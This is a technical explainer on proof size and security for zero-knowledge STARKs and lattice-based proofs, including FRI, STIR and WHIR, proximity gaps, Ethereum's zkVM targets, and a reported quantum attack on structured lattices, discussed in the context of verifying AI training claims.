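A STARK proof consists mostly of opened positions, each with some values and a Merkle path. The number of positions depends on the rate of the error-correcting code. If a polynomial has T coefficients and the prover commits to its values at N points, the rate is T/N. The eightfold extension in the first section had a rate of 1/8.

At a lower rate, a false list differs from every valid polynomial at more of its points, so each check is more likely to expose it. With the bounds that cryptographers have proved for the codes in use, a forger passes one check with a probability of roughly √ρ, where ρ is the rate. At a rate of 1/4, each check halves the forger's chance and adds one bit of security. Reaching λ bits takes about

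q = 2λ / log₂(1/ρ)

positions. The table applies this to 120 bits of security, a polynomial with 2^20 coefficients (about a million) and 32-byte hashes.

| Rate | Points to commit to | Positions to open | Merkle paths in one tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.1 million | 240 | 161 kB |
| 1/4 | 4.2 million | 120 | 84 kB |
| 1/8 | 8.4 million | 80 | 59 kB |
| 1/16 | 16.8 million | 60 | 46 kB |
| 1/64 | 67.1 million | 40 | 33 kB |

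Each halving of the rate doubles the prover's hashing and memory. The first halving shrinks the proof by 77 kilobytes, but going from 1/8 to 1/16 shrinks it by only 13. A prover would therefore use a high rate for the million segments of a long run and a low rate for the last STARK.

Other savings don't depend on the rate. Paths from different positions overlap near the root, and *The Definitive CSP* reports that sending each shared hash only once saves 10 to 15 per cent of the proof. Grinding requires the prover to find a number that gives a hash starting with, say, 20 zero bits before it learns which positions to open. An honest prover does this once, in about a million tries, but a forger has to repeat it for every attempted forgery. Grinding supplies 20 of the 120 bits, so at a rate of 1/4 the prover opens 100 positions instead of 120.

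### FRI, STIR and WHIR

The table counts one tree, but FRI needs several, because the prover commits to a new list after each fold. Here is one fold of the polynomial

f(X) = 3 + 2X + X² + 4X³.

1. The prover commits to the values of f.
2. The verifier sends a random number, say 5.
3. The prover separates the even powers, 3 + X², from the odd powers, X(2 + 4X²). Writing Y for X², the prover combines the two parts into (3 + Y) + 5(2 + 4Y) = 13 + 21Y.
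4. The prover commits to the values of this new polynomial, which has half as many coefficients. It also needs half as many points, since x and −x have the same square.
5. After enough folds, the prover sends the few remaining coefficients in full.

The verifier then checks the folds at random positions. At x = 2, the prover opens f(2) = 43 and f(−2) = −29. Half their sum is 7, and half their difference, divided by x, is 18, so the folded polynomial must equal 7 + 5·18 = 97 at Y = 4. It does, because 13 + 21·4 = 97.

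To use fewer trees, a prover can fold four times between commitments, which divides the number of coefficients by 16. A polynomial with 2^20 coefficients then needs four trees before only 16 coefficients remain. FRI also divides the number of points by 16, so the rate stays the same and every list needs the full 120 openings.

STIR, a successor to FRI, also divides the number of coefficients by 16 each round but only halves the number of points. The rate therefore falls by a factor of eight per round, and later lists need far fewer openings.

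| List | FRI: rate | FRI: openings | STIR: rate | STIR: openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 120 | 1/4 | 120 |
| Second | 1/4 | 120 | 1/32 | 48 |
| Third | 1/4 | 120 | 1/256 | 30 |
| Fourth | 1/4 | 120 | 1/2,048 | 22 |

If each opening reveals 16 values of 16 bytes, the FRI proof takes about 307 kilobytes and the STIR proof about 177. The STIR prover commits to about 1.8 times as many values because the later lists are longer.

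In STIR, the points of a new list no longer match those of the old one, so the protocol must link the two lists another way. The verifier computes some values of the folded polynomial from the old list, and the prover builds them into the next polynomial by division, using the same divisibility rule as KZG.

WHIR keeps STIR's falling rate but replaces the divisions with the sumcheck protocol. It turns the claim that a polynomial has the value y at z into a claim about a weighted sum, and each random number that folds the polynomial also shortens the sum. The same protocol can therefore test the degree and prove values at chosen points, which makes WHIR a complete polynomial commitment. *WHIR for Ethereum* explains that WHIR suits systems built on multilinear polynomials, where FRI works less well. SP1 6 is one such system.

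### What leanVM achieves

leanEthereum's *leanVM* documents a small zkVM that uses WHIR. Ethereum's developers are building it to replace today's elliptic-curve signatures on blocks with hash-based ones. Hash-based signatures are much larger, so leanVM proves that many of them are valid and publishes only the proof. A later version of *leanVM* lists these results for a laptop with an Apple M4 Max processor, where one KiB is 1,024 bytes.

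| Rate | Signatures per second | Size with proven security | Size under the proximity-gaps conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,426 | 327 KiB | 171 KiB |
| 1/4 | 1,027 | 220 KiB | 122 KiB |

The speeds are for proven security. Lowering the rate from 1/2 to 1/4 makes the proof a third smaller and the prover 28 per cent slower. Relying on the conjecture instead would cut the proof size almost in half and hardly affect the speed.

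Merging several proofs into one barely increases the proof size. In the earlier version, at a rate of 1/4 and with proven security, a proof that verified one earlier proof was 188 KiB, and one that verified four was 206 KiB.

leanVM has its own small programming language and doesn't run ordinary compiled programs. Its figures are therefore a guide to what a modern last STARK could look like, but RISC Zero and SP1 would need new circuits to match them. leanVM also has an advantage that doesn't show up in the sizes. On 3 November 2026 Justin Drake announced its end-to-end formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code matches its specification, according to 蕃新聞's *以太坊leanVM完成形式化驗證 後量子轉型目標提前至2028年底* (2026). That protects against missing checks of the kind that weakened SP1's recursion circuit, provided the specification itself includes them.

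### The proximity-gaps conjecture

A STARK prover adds the columns of the trace together with random weights and runs FRI or WHIR only on the sum, instead of separately on every column. This is safe only if a false column almost always makes the sum false too, which proximity gaps guarantee.

*Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) defines a proximity gap. A list is δ-close to the code if changing at most a fraction δ of its entries turns it into the values of a low-degree polynomial. A code has a proximity gap at δ if, in any family of lists formed by such sums, either all the lists are δ-close or most of them are not. This prevents a false column from going undetected in a large share of the sums.

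A larger δ lets the verifier check fewer positions, because a list that isn't δ-close passes one check with a probability below 1 − δ. Cryptographers had proved the gap up to about the Johnson radius, δ = 1 − √ρ, and many conjectured that it continued almost to capacity, δ = 1 − ρ. At a rate of 1/4, the Johnson radius is 1/2 and capacity is 3/4, so a check adds one bit of security at the first limit and two at the second. This is why the conjecture nearly halves the size of leanVM's proofs. The first section's figure of three bits per position also relied on the conjecture.

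In late 2025 several groups disproved the strongest form of the conjecture, which extends up to capacity. Chai and Fan (2026), in *Action–Orbit FRI Soundness Above the Johnson Radius*, credit the disproofs to Crites and Stewart, Diamond and Gruen, and a third group. *Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* counts six papers on the subject in November 2025 alone, some with negative results and some with better proofs.

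The disproof affects distances close to capacity. A weaker conjecture could still hold for much of the range between the two limits. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys the remaining questions. Goyal and Guruswami proved gaps almost up to capacity for some related codes, including codes with randomly chosen evaluation points. Practical STARKs use regularly spaced points because the fast Fourier transform needs them, so they can't rely on this result directly.

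Estimates of the lost security differ. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, warned that a system advertised at 100 bits "might actually be 80", while Zero Knowledge's *Exploring lean Ethereum* describes the losses as small. Both can be right, because the loss depends on how close a system's parameters are to capacity. A failed conjecture removes a reason to believe that 40 positions are enough, but it doesn't give a forger a way to pass the checks at those positions.

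The practical response has been to accept larger proofs in exchange for proven security, as leanVM now does by default. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that nearly all hash-based proofs in production depend on proximity gaps and have their full 128 bits of security only if the conjectures hold. It announces a public contest in which people use AI agents to raise the proven security of one test case, with the proof checker Lean verifying every entry. According to Zero Knowledge, a separate million-dollar prize rewards progress on the conjectures. Any success would let provers open fewer positions and publish smaller proofs.

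Proven bits can't be compared directly with the bits usually given for a curve. If a STARK has 100 proven bits, no attack on the ideal protocol can take fewer than about 2^100 steps. BN254's figure of 100 bits reflected only the number of steps in the best published attack, so it could fall to a reported 85 without any change to the curve.

### The Ethereum Foundation's targets

The Ethereum Foundation wants zkVMs to prove Ethereum's blocks, and Kadianakis set three milestones for the teams building these zkVMs. The Foundation later moved the last deadline from the end of December to early December (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026, *zkEVM Security Sprint*).

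| Deadline | Proven security | Largest final proof | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2026 | – | – | enter all circuits into soundcalc, the Foundation's security calculator |
| End of May 2026 | 100 bits | 600 KiB | describe the recursion and sketch why it is sound |
| Early December 2026 | 128 bits | 300 KiB | give a formal security argument for the recursion |

Under this plan, the computers that run Ethereum's network would check the proofs themselves, so nobody would pay by the byte to have a contract check them. The proofs would still have to be small enough to spread quickly through the network, but the 300 KiB limit is larger than RISC Zero's present STARK, so an unwrapped STARK could fit.

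As of 6 December 2026, there seems to be no public assessment of whether any team has met the December targets. The available figures suggest that the targets were close but difficult to reach. leanVM's 220 KiB proof is well within the size limit, but leanEthereum rates its proven security at about 124 bits and says that reaching 128 requires longer hashes. L2BEAT rates SP1 6 at 98 bits, two bits short of even the May target. Starknet's documentation listed RISC Zero at 96 bits in 2025, and if that figure assumed the conjecture, the proven level would be lower.

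eth-act, a guide for Ethereum developers, allows around 100 bits of security while proofs are optional and little money depends on them, but sets a target of at least 128 bits before proofs become mandatory. A proof about a training run could stay relevant for years and may come from a developer with enormous computing power, so the 128-bit target suits it better.

### Checking STARKs on blockchains

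Some blockchain projects check hash-based proofs without a wrapper, although most of the examples are prototypes.

| System | Proof size | Cost of checking | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarkNet on Ethereum | – | about 5 million gas | in use (2021 figure) |
| WHIR verifier on Ethereum | – | 1.9 million gas | prototype |
| Yano's verifier on Solana | 4.4 kB | 1.1 million compute units | test network |
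| Seed recovery for Bitcoin | 223 kB | 0.03 s on a laptop | prototype outside the blockchain |
| OP_STARK_VERIFY for Bitcoin | about 50 kB | about 30 ms | proposal |

StarkWare's StarkNet bundles many transactions into one proof for Ethereum. A proof that costs 5 million gas and covers 10,000 transactions works out to 500 gas per transaction. *The Definitive CSP* considers the total acceptable for such a service, but not for a single user who must pay it alone. A developer with one training claim would also have to pay it alone, unless a registry merges many claims.

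StarkWare's contracts save some gas by setting part of each Merkle hash to zero, because Ethereum charges less for zero bytes. This saves another 15 to 18 per cent of the data, but shorter hashes are less secure. If 160 bits remain, finding a collision takes about 2^80 steps.

The WHIR prototype uses less than half as much gas as StarkNet's verifier did. It also uses less than one verifier for a PLONK-style proof, which takes 2.4 million gas in the same comparison, while Groth16 takes 348,000. But the prototype's parameters may not reach 128 bits of security, and the same caution applies to the smallest proof in *The Definitive CSP*, at 13,995 bytes. That test aimed for 80 bits, obtained 30 of them by grinding, used a rate of 1/64 and assumed security up to capacity. Under that assumption, the remaining 50 bits take about nine openings in the first list. They would take 17 with the proven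 bound, and raising the target to 128 bits as well would take 33.

#### Solana

In *Full L1 On-Chain ZK-STARK+PQC Verification on Solana*, Yano (2025) measured the verifier over 100 runs on a test network. Checking the 4,437-byte STARK took 1.1 million compute units on average and never more than 1.19 million, within Solana's limit of 1.4 million per transaction. Checking a hash-based signature in a separate step took another 500,000 units.

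Yano found that the units needed to verify a proof grow roughly in proportion to its size, at about 249 per byte. At that rate, a 200-kilobyte STARK from RISC Zero would need about 50 million units. The verifier would have to split the work across at least 36 transactions and save its progress between them, and the prover would have to upload the proof in more than 200 pieces of 900 bytes. This extrapolation is rough because different proof systems mix hashing and arithmetic differently, but it shows that a zkVM's proof would take far more work to verify than Yano's small one.

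#### Bitcoin

*Post-Quantum BIP-86 Recovery via zk-STARK Proof of BIP-32 Seed Knowledge* (Osuntokun, 2026) describes a prototype built on RISC Zero for Bitcoin owners who fail to move their coins before quantum computers arrive. Most wallets derive their keys from a secret seed by hashing. A quantum attacker could calculate a private key from a public one but couldn't work back to the seed, so owners could still prove ownership by proving they know the seed.

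The first proof was a list of segment STARKs totaling 1.8 megabytes. Another developer suggested merging them with recursion, which reduced the proof to 222,668 bytes. Proving time rose from 49 to 64 seconds on a laptop with an M4 Max processor, and checking time fell from 0.10 to 0.03 seconds.

A participant called conduition then pointed out that the program didn't need any elliptic-curve arithmetic, since proving a single hashing step of the key derivation would be enough. This reduced the proving time to under 3 seconds, but the final proof was still exactly 222,668 bytes. A simpler program takes less computation to prove, but the size of the last STARK depends only on the recursion circuit and its parameters.

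Bitcoin can't check such proofs today, and some participants doubted that it ever should. One objected to the original proof's size and the verifier's complexity. Recursion largely solves the size problem, although about 18 of the smaller proofs would still fill a block. The verifier would still be complex. For this purpose, conduition prefers a method in which the owner first commits to the secret and later reveals it, which takes only a few hundred bytes. That method needs no proof system, but it wouldn't help with a claim about a long computation.

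Another participant noticed that the proof wasn't tied to a particular payment, so a thief could copy it and send the coins elsewhere. Similarly, a competitor could present a published training proof as their own if its public output doesn't name the developer.

*Proposal*, a forum post about Bitcoin, suggests adding an instruction called OP_STARK_VERIFY that checks a STARK directly. A StarkWare pipeline with one compression step produces a proof of about 500 kilobytes. Two further rounds with StarkWare's older prover, Stone, reduce it to about 50 kilobytes. Both sizes are after ordinary file compression, and either proof takes 25 to 30 milliseconds to check. The last rounds use slower settings, and the developers typically change the hash function there, much as RISC Zero does before its Groth16 step. If the 50-kilobyte proof relies on the conjecture, a version with proven security would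 be nearly twice as large.

Without a built-in instruction, the verifier could be built from simpler Bitcoin instructions, including OP_CAT, which joins two pieces of data and is not active on Bitcoin. According to the same discussion, checking one STARK would then take 175 transactions totaling 7.3 megabytes.

Critics of the proposal worry most that the verifier would be hard to change once adopted. Developers can replace a faulty verifier on an ordinary computer, and often in an Ethereum application, but changing Bitcoin's rules requires agreement across the whole network. The proposal would also tie Bitcoin to one STARK design in a field that changes quickly. Its defenders reply that a verifier is much smaller than people assume, and one describes a version with about a thousand lines of code.

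StarkWare's network, Starknet, is still looking for ways to make its proofs smaller, and in November 2026 it invited outside contributors to help. EconoTimes' *Starknet Seeks Contributor Ideas for Smaller STARK Proofs* (2026) reported no results at that point.

### What an unwrapped proof still relies on

Without the wrapper, the proof no longer depends on the curve or the ceremony, but the software that checks the STARK must still be correct. In October 2026 Succinct fixed a flaw in SP1's ordinary verifier that affected versions 6.0.0 to 6.8.0. A malicious prover could misstate the dimensions of some data and possibly get a false proof accepted, according to EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026). The flaw mattered when someone gave core or compressed proofs directly to this verifier, as a regulator without a wrapper would. Anyone who rechecks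 archived STARKs from those versions should use a repaired verifier.

The Merkle trees require a collision-resistant hash function. On ordinary computers, finding a collision in a 256-bit hash takes about 2^128 steps. Osuntokun describes the best known quantum method, by Brassard, Høyer and Tapp, which takes about 2^(n/3) steps for an n-bit hash. For a 256-bit hash, that is about 2^85 steps, the same as the reported attack on BN254. But the hash attack needs a large quantum computer and an impossible amount of memory, while the BN254 attack runs on ordinary machines. Using a 384-bit hash would restore 128-bit security even against this quantum method, but would make the Merkle paths 50% longer.

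#### The Fiat–Shamir step

Because a STARK's random numbers come from a hash, a forger can privately try one false commitment after another until the hash selects positions that miss the errors. If the checks provide 120 bits of security, this takes about 2^120 attempts on an ordinary computer. Grover's algorithm would reduce that to about 2^60 on a quantum computer.

That attack's 2^60 attempts would still take about 37 million years at a thousand attempts a second, which is a generous rate for a quantum computer. Grover's algorithm gains little from extra machines, since a million of them would make the search only a thousand times faster. Someone who still wants a nominal 120 bits of security against this attack can open twice as many positions, which nearly doubles the size of the proof.

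The formal argument is weaker than it looks from the arithmetic, because it treats the hash as a perfectly random function that a quantum attacker can query, and no real hash function is perfectly random. Cryptographers have only sketched the security proof for RISC Zero's system in this setting.

#### Poseidon or Keccak

The choice of hash function is the most open question. Both zkVMs use versions of Poseidon because it needs few multiplications inside a proof, but cryptographers have studied it for much less time than they have studied conventional hashes. An attack on Poseidon would let someone forge an inner STARK proof of a false statement, and a wrapper would not protect against this.

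In November 2026, Ethereum Foundation researchers compared five hash functions for the network's move to hash-based cryptography and recommended Keccak-256, which Ethereum already uses (Danga, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*). They wanted the hash with the most public analysis and a wide safety margin. BLAKE3 was faster to prove, but they rejected it because it has had less scrutiny and uses only seven rounds.

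Proving Keccak has become fast enough for this purpose. leanVM can prove more than 500,000 Keccak operations a second on the researchers' target hardware. The FRI example above has 5,760 hashes in its Merkle paths, so proving them at that rate would take about 12 milliseconds.

Without a Groth16 circuit after it, the last STARK doesn't need the special version of Poseidon for BN254 either. RISC Zero or SP1 could build its Merkle trees with Keccak or SHA-256 and skip the slow change of hash that took 41 seconds on the laptop. The proof would still depend on Poseidon, because the last STARK only shows that the recursion circuit accepted the earlier ones. A forger who could find collisions in their Poseidon hashes could get that circuit to accept a false proof, so the developers would have to replace the hash at every stage to remove the dependence.

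## Lattice-based proofs as the last step

A proof can also avoid elliptic curves by using lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and lattice cryptography relies on it being hard to find grid points close to the origin. The newest lattice proofs are less than half as long as RISC Zero's last STARK. But they rely on a family of problems for which Anthropic's AI, Claude, found a new quantum attack in November 2026.

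### How a lattice commitment works

The basic commitment dates from 1996, as Nguyen, in *Towards Fast Verification*, explains. To commit to a vector s of small numbers, the prover multiplies it by a public random matrix A and publishes

t = A·s mod q.

As a toy example, let A have a single row, (23, 57, 81, 34), let q be 101, and let the entries of s be 0 or 1. The vector s = (1, 0, 1, 1) gives 23 + 81 + 34 = 138, so t is 37.

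Without the limit on the entries, a cheating developer could easily switch to another vector. For example, (0, 29, 0, 0) has the same commitment, because 29 × 57 = 1,653 also leaves 37. With the limit, the developer has to find a second short vector with the same commitment, such as (0, 1, 1, 0) in this tiny example. Subtracting it from s gives (1, −1, 0, 1), a short vector that A turns into zero. Any two different short vectors with the same commitment produce such a difference. Finding a short nonzero vector that A turns into zero is called the short integer solution problem, or SIS, and nobody knows a feasible way to solve it for the much larger matrices in real systems. The commitment needs no trusted setup, because anyone can derive the matrix from a hash.

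These commitments can be added together, which is why the proofs can be shorter than hash-based ones. Suppose the prover has also committed to s′ = (0, 1, 0, 1), which gives t′ = 91. The verifier picks a random weight, say 2, and the prover sends s + 2s′ = (1, 2, 1, 3). Multiplying this by A gives 320, while 37 + 2 × 91 is 219. Both leave a remainder of 17 when divided by 101, so the verifier has tested two commitments with one vector. The verifier must now accept vectors with somewhat larger entries, and the designers must choose a matrix that is still secure when those are allowed.

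A prover with a million numbers can arrange them as a thousand vectors of a thousand numbers and combine the vectors in this way. Merkle roots can't be added, so a STARK verifier has to look at individual entries, each with its own path of hashes. Curve points can be added, as lattice commitments can, but each point takes only 32 or 64 bytes, whereas a lattice commitment is a whole list of numbers. Lattice proofs therefore tend to be shorter than STARKs but much longer than Groth16 proofs.

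Storing and multiplying a large random matrix is slow, so practical schemes build it from square blocks with a regular pattern. In each block, every column is the previous one shifted down by one place, with the bottom number moved to the top and its sign changed. The first column therefore determines the whole block, so 256 numbers are enough to specify all 65,536 entries of a 256-by-256 block. Multiplying by such a block is equivalent to multiplying by a polynomial modulo Xⁿ + 1, where n, the degree, is the block's width. The rank k is roughly the number of blocks along one side of the matrix. SIS with such a matrix is called Module-SIS, and its lattices are called structured.

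### From Greyhound to Lattice Jolt

Greyhound, a polynomial commitment scheme from 2024, arranges the coefficients in a square in this way. It then uses LaBRADOR, a lattice proof system, to prove knowledge of the remaining short vectors without sending them in full. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* reports that the two together can prove a value of a polynomial of degree 2^30, about a billion, in tens of kilobytes. A later scheme, Jindo, reduced proof sizes by a further factor of 4.8 compared with earlier lattice work. These figures cover only the commitment, and a proof of a program run also needs an interactive part such as sumcheck.

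*Hachi* (Nguyen, O'Rourke and Zhang, 2026) adapts the approach to multilinear polynomials and verifies proofs 12.5 times faster than Greyhound. The verifier's work still grows with the square root of the number of coefficients, whereas a STARK verifier's work depends on the logarithm. For a billion coefficients, the square root is about 33,000 and the logarithm is about 30.

Hachi's successor, Akita, is the first of these schemes to be used in a well-known zkVM. LayerZero (2026), the blockchain company that led Akita's development, reports proofs of 65 to 80 kilobytes. In September 2026 a16z crypto, part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, released Lattice Jolt, a version of the zkVM Jolt that uses Akita instead of an elliptic-curve commitment. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* compares the two versions on a MacBook.

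| | Elliptic-curve Jolt | Lattice Jolt |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the main processor | over 1 million cycles per second | over 2 million |
| Speed with the graphics processor | about 4 million | over 10 million |
| Memory | about 300 bytes per cycle | 200 bytes per cycle |
| Proof size | – | under 100 KB |

On the same hardware, the lattice version is therefore two to three times as fast. Most of the gain comes from using 128-bit numbers instead of 256-bit ones, because multiplying two 128-bit numbers takes 4 word multiplications instead of 16. a16z crypto also reports an improvement from 1 million to 10 million cycles per second, but The Quantum Insider's *a16z Crypto Rebuilds Jolt Proof System With Post-Quantum Security And Faster Performance* points out that this includes gains from new code and the graphics processor.

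Lattice Jolt is a complete proof system that proves a program's execution directly rather than wrapping a STARK, so a RISC Zero or SP1 user can't simply add it as a last step. Like SP1's STARKs, its proofs are not zero-knowledge, although a16z crypto plans to add this property.

### Could a lattice proof wrap a STARK?

Nobody seems to have published a lattice proof that wraps a STARK. In principle, a developer could compile the STARK verifier as an ordinary program and run it in Lattice Jolt. The FRI example in the previous section has 5,760 hashes in its Merkle paths. If each takes about 5,000 processor cycles, the hashing comes to about 29 million cycles, which the laptop's main processor would prove in less than 15 seconds.

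Such a wrapper would shrink RISC Zero's 217-kilobyte STARK to under 100 kilobytes. It would lower costs on Ethereum much less than Groth16 does, because posting 100 kilobytes there takes at least 4 million gas, about 15 times the gas needed to verify SP1's Groth16 proof. As with Groth16, the wrapped proof would be no stronger than the weaker of its two layers.

Proving the whole run in Lattice Jolt would avoid the STARK, but memory limits how long the run can be. At 200 bytes per cycle, a billion cycles need 200 gigabytes and a trillion need 200 terabytes. LayerZero expects Akita's low memory use to let provers handle enormous programs without recursion, but at this rate a trillion-cycle run would still have to be split. Merging the pieces is harder than merging STARKs. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* reports that the Swiss cryptologist Renz considers batching and recursion the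 remaining bottlenecks for lattice commitments. For very long runs, a lattice wrapper around merged STARKs may therefore be easier to build than a pipeline that uses lattices throughout.

### The quantum attack of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published several papers on lattices, with results found by unreleased Claude models, as Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, published an assessment the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as roughly

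n^(poly(k) · log n),

where n is the degree, k is the rank and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank this is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. The table compares n^(log₂ n) with an exponential attack that takes 2^(n/2) steps.

| Degree n | Exponential attack | Quasi-polynomial attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^64 |
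| 512 | 2^256 | 2^81 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^100 |

These numbers illustrate only how fast the operation count grows, because they leave out the constants and the effect of the rank, which both matter enormously in practice. CIRG considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main US standards for post-quantum key exchange and signatures, at their smallest permitted sizes. The new attack on either would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer, but are still far out of reach. By comparison, the quantum attack on Bitcoin's elliptic curve needs at most 90 million Toffoli gates, or about 2^26.

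The two standards also keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k. Because k is in the formula's exponent, raising it makes the new attack much slower. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, first concluded from the paper's title that the structured problems Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. After Anthropic released the paper, he added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can reduce how much higher rank slows the attack, according to Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

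CIRG concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards but expects improvements soon. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and designing systems so operators can replace a broken scheme quickly. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys is a greater risk than the attack.

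On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It also called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections urgently, given how quickly AI is advancing. But Anthropic told Reuters that the algorithm had lowered the company's "long-term confidence" in two of the standards (Tsai).

### Whether the attack affects Akita

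The new algorithm applies to the kind of problem behind Akita. CIRG's assessment names only versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, but a16z crypto says the algorithm also targets Module-SIS, according to EconoTimes' *a16z Urges Broader Post-Quantum Defenses After Anthropic Presents Algorithm* (2026). This is plausible because the vectors that A maps to zero form a lattice, and breaking the commitment means finding a short vector in that lattice.

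a16z crypto says that older quantum attacks are still faster than this one at the sizes Akita uses, so Lattice Jolt's estimated security hasn't changed (EconoTimes, *Andreessen Horowitz Says Anthropic Result Does Not Change Current Security Estimates*, 2026). This is probably right, given the enormous resources that CIRG found the attack would need for similar lattices. But it is the developers' own assessment, and neither CIRG's estimate nor NIST's statement covers Akita. Each lattice scheme has its own degree, rank, modulus and limit on vector length, so an estimate for ML-DSA doesn't carry over to Akita.

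If the attack improves, a16z crypto expects different parameters could preserve much of Jolt's speed and small proof size. Using unstructured lattices would be a more thorough remedy. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on those, and CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that they are secure. But without the repeating pattern, a 256-by-256 block needs 65,536 independent numbers instead of 256, which would remove much of the efficiency.

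Breaking the lattice assumption later would affect soundness but not necessarily privacy. According to a16z crypto, the planned zero-knowledge version of Lattice Jolt would keep the private data in old proofs secret even if someone solved the lattice problem decades later. Groth16 proofs would also keep their private data secret if Groth16's own assumptions were broken.

### Smaller proofs, younger assumptions

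a16z crypto disputes the common view that hash-based proofs are the cautious choice. It points out that many of them rely on Poseidon and on proximity-gap conjectures. Many also aim for less than 128 bits of security. In hash-based systems, a16z crypto explains, the chance of error grows in proportion to the length of the computation, so a billion steps (about 2^30) in a 128-bit field leave about 98 bits. In Lattice Jolt the chance of error grows only with the logarithm, which is 30, so about 123 bits remain.

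These are fair criticisms of many deployed systems, but engineers can fix all three problems if they accept lower speed or larger proofs. They can use Keccak, rely only on proven bounds (as leanVM does), and choose a larger field. Removing the structured matrix from a lattice proof is harder, because much of the proof's efficiency comes from that structure.

Recent work has also raised doubts about structured lattices. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that attacks had damaged ideal lattices, the case of rank 1, so badly that no expert would now recommend them as a foundation for security. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme. CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential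 time. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems. None of these results breaks Akita, but collision-resistant hash functions such as SHA-256 and Keccak have no comparable algebraic structure for an attacker to exploit.

For a training claim that must stay credible for years, a STARK with a conventional hash and proven bounds is therefore the safer choice. Saving 100 kilobytes makes no practical difference to a regulator with a laptop. Faster proving would be more valuable, but a16z crypto compared Lattice Jolt with Jolt's own elliptic-curve version, which doesn't show that it would be faster than RISC Zero or SP1 on the same machine. Proving a run still takes about 10,000 times as much work as the run itself, so a full proof of a $100 million training run would cost about a trillion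 dollars.

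## Protecting proofs that stay wrapped

Some developers will keep a pairing-based wrapper, usually because a contract on Ethereum has to check the proof. They can limit the damage if BN254 or the setup fails, but different measures help in different situations. For example, an archived STARK proof can settle a dispute years later, but it can't stop a contract from immediately paying out on a forged proof.

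### Archiving and dating the inner STARK

The least demanding measure is to keep the last STARK, which remains hard to forge even after someone breaks the curve. It is about 200 kilobytes. Storing 10,000 of them would take about 3 gigabytes even if each were 300 KiB, the limit Kadianakis set for Ethereum's future proofs.

On the day the developer publishes the outer proof, they should also publish a record that ties the two together:

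R = hash(outer proof, public inputs, verifier version, hash(STARK, salt)).

The salt is a random number that the developer keeps with the STARK. If the hash had no salt, someone who guessed the training data might be able to rebuild the STARK and confirm the guess by comparing hashes.

As long as nobody can forge STARKs, an archived STARK is good evidence even without a date. The date matters if someone later finds a flaw in Poseidon or in the verifier software. A developer who first learns to forge STARKs in 2030 can't make one that matches a hash published in 2027.

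The record doesn't show that the archived file is a valid STARK. A dishonest developer could publish the hash of a random file, and nobody would notice until someone asked for the STARK. A regulator can prevent this by checking every STARK when the developer files the claim, or by demanding a random sample at short notice.

A registry can date many records at once by putting them in a Merkle tree and publishing the root. With 1,000 records, each developer needs to keep only ten hashes, or 320 bytes, to prove that a record was in the tree. The registry should publish the root in several places. Bitcoin is a good choice because its miners secure the order of blocks with hashing. Ethereum is a weaker choice because, as Halvorsen reported, Buterin has doubts about its validators' signatures.

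The developer must also keep the proofs of the individual segments to guard against a flaw in the recursion circuit, like the one in SP1 6.0.2. For a run of a trillion cycles, these proofs take up 270 gigabytes, and storing them for ten years would cost about $650 at two cents per gigabyte per month.

### Requiring two proofs

A second proof system improves security only if the verifier requires both proofs. Suppose the chance that someone will learn to forge proofs within ten years is 30 per cent for system A and 2 per cent for system B, and that the two events are independent.

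| Rule | Chance that a forger can pass |
|---|---|
| Proof from A | 30% |
| Proof from B | 2% |
| Proof from either | 31.4% |
| Proofs from both | 0.6% |

Accepting either proof is slightly worse than using A alone, because a forger can then succeed by breaking either system. Requiring both is never worse than using the stronger system alone, but the 0.6 per cent figure holds only if the systems fail independently.

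Groth16 proofs from RISC Zero and SP1 would not be independent in this sense. The pair would protect against a coding error in one zkVM, but not against a break in BN254, which both proofs depend on.

Requiring both a Groth16 proof and its inner STARK is exactly as secure as requiring the STARK alone, because anyone who can forge the STARK can also wrap the forgery in a valid Groth16 proof. Protecting against flaws in the STARK takes a second zkVM, so the developer has to prove the whole run twice.

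The rollup Base, a network that processes transactions outside Ethereum and posts the results there, combines two different kinds of proof. Base's *Proof Contracts* describes one from SP1 and one from secure hardware that signs the results it calculates. The earliest a result can become final is after seven days with one proof, or after one day with both. Base can also set its contracts to require both proofs.

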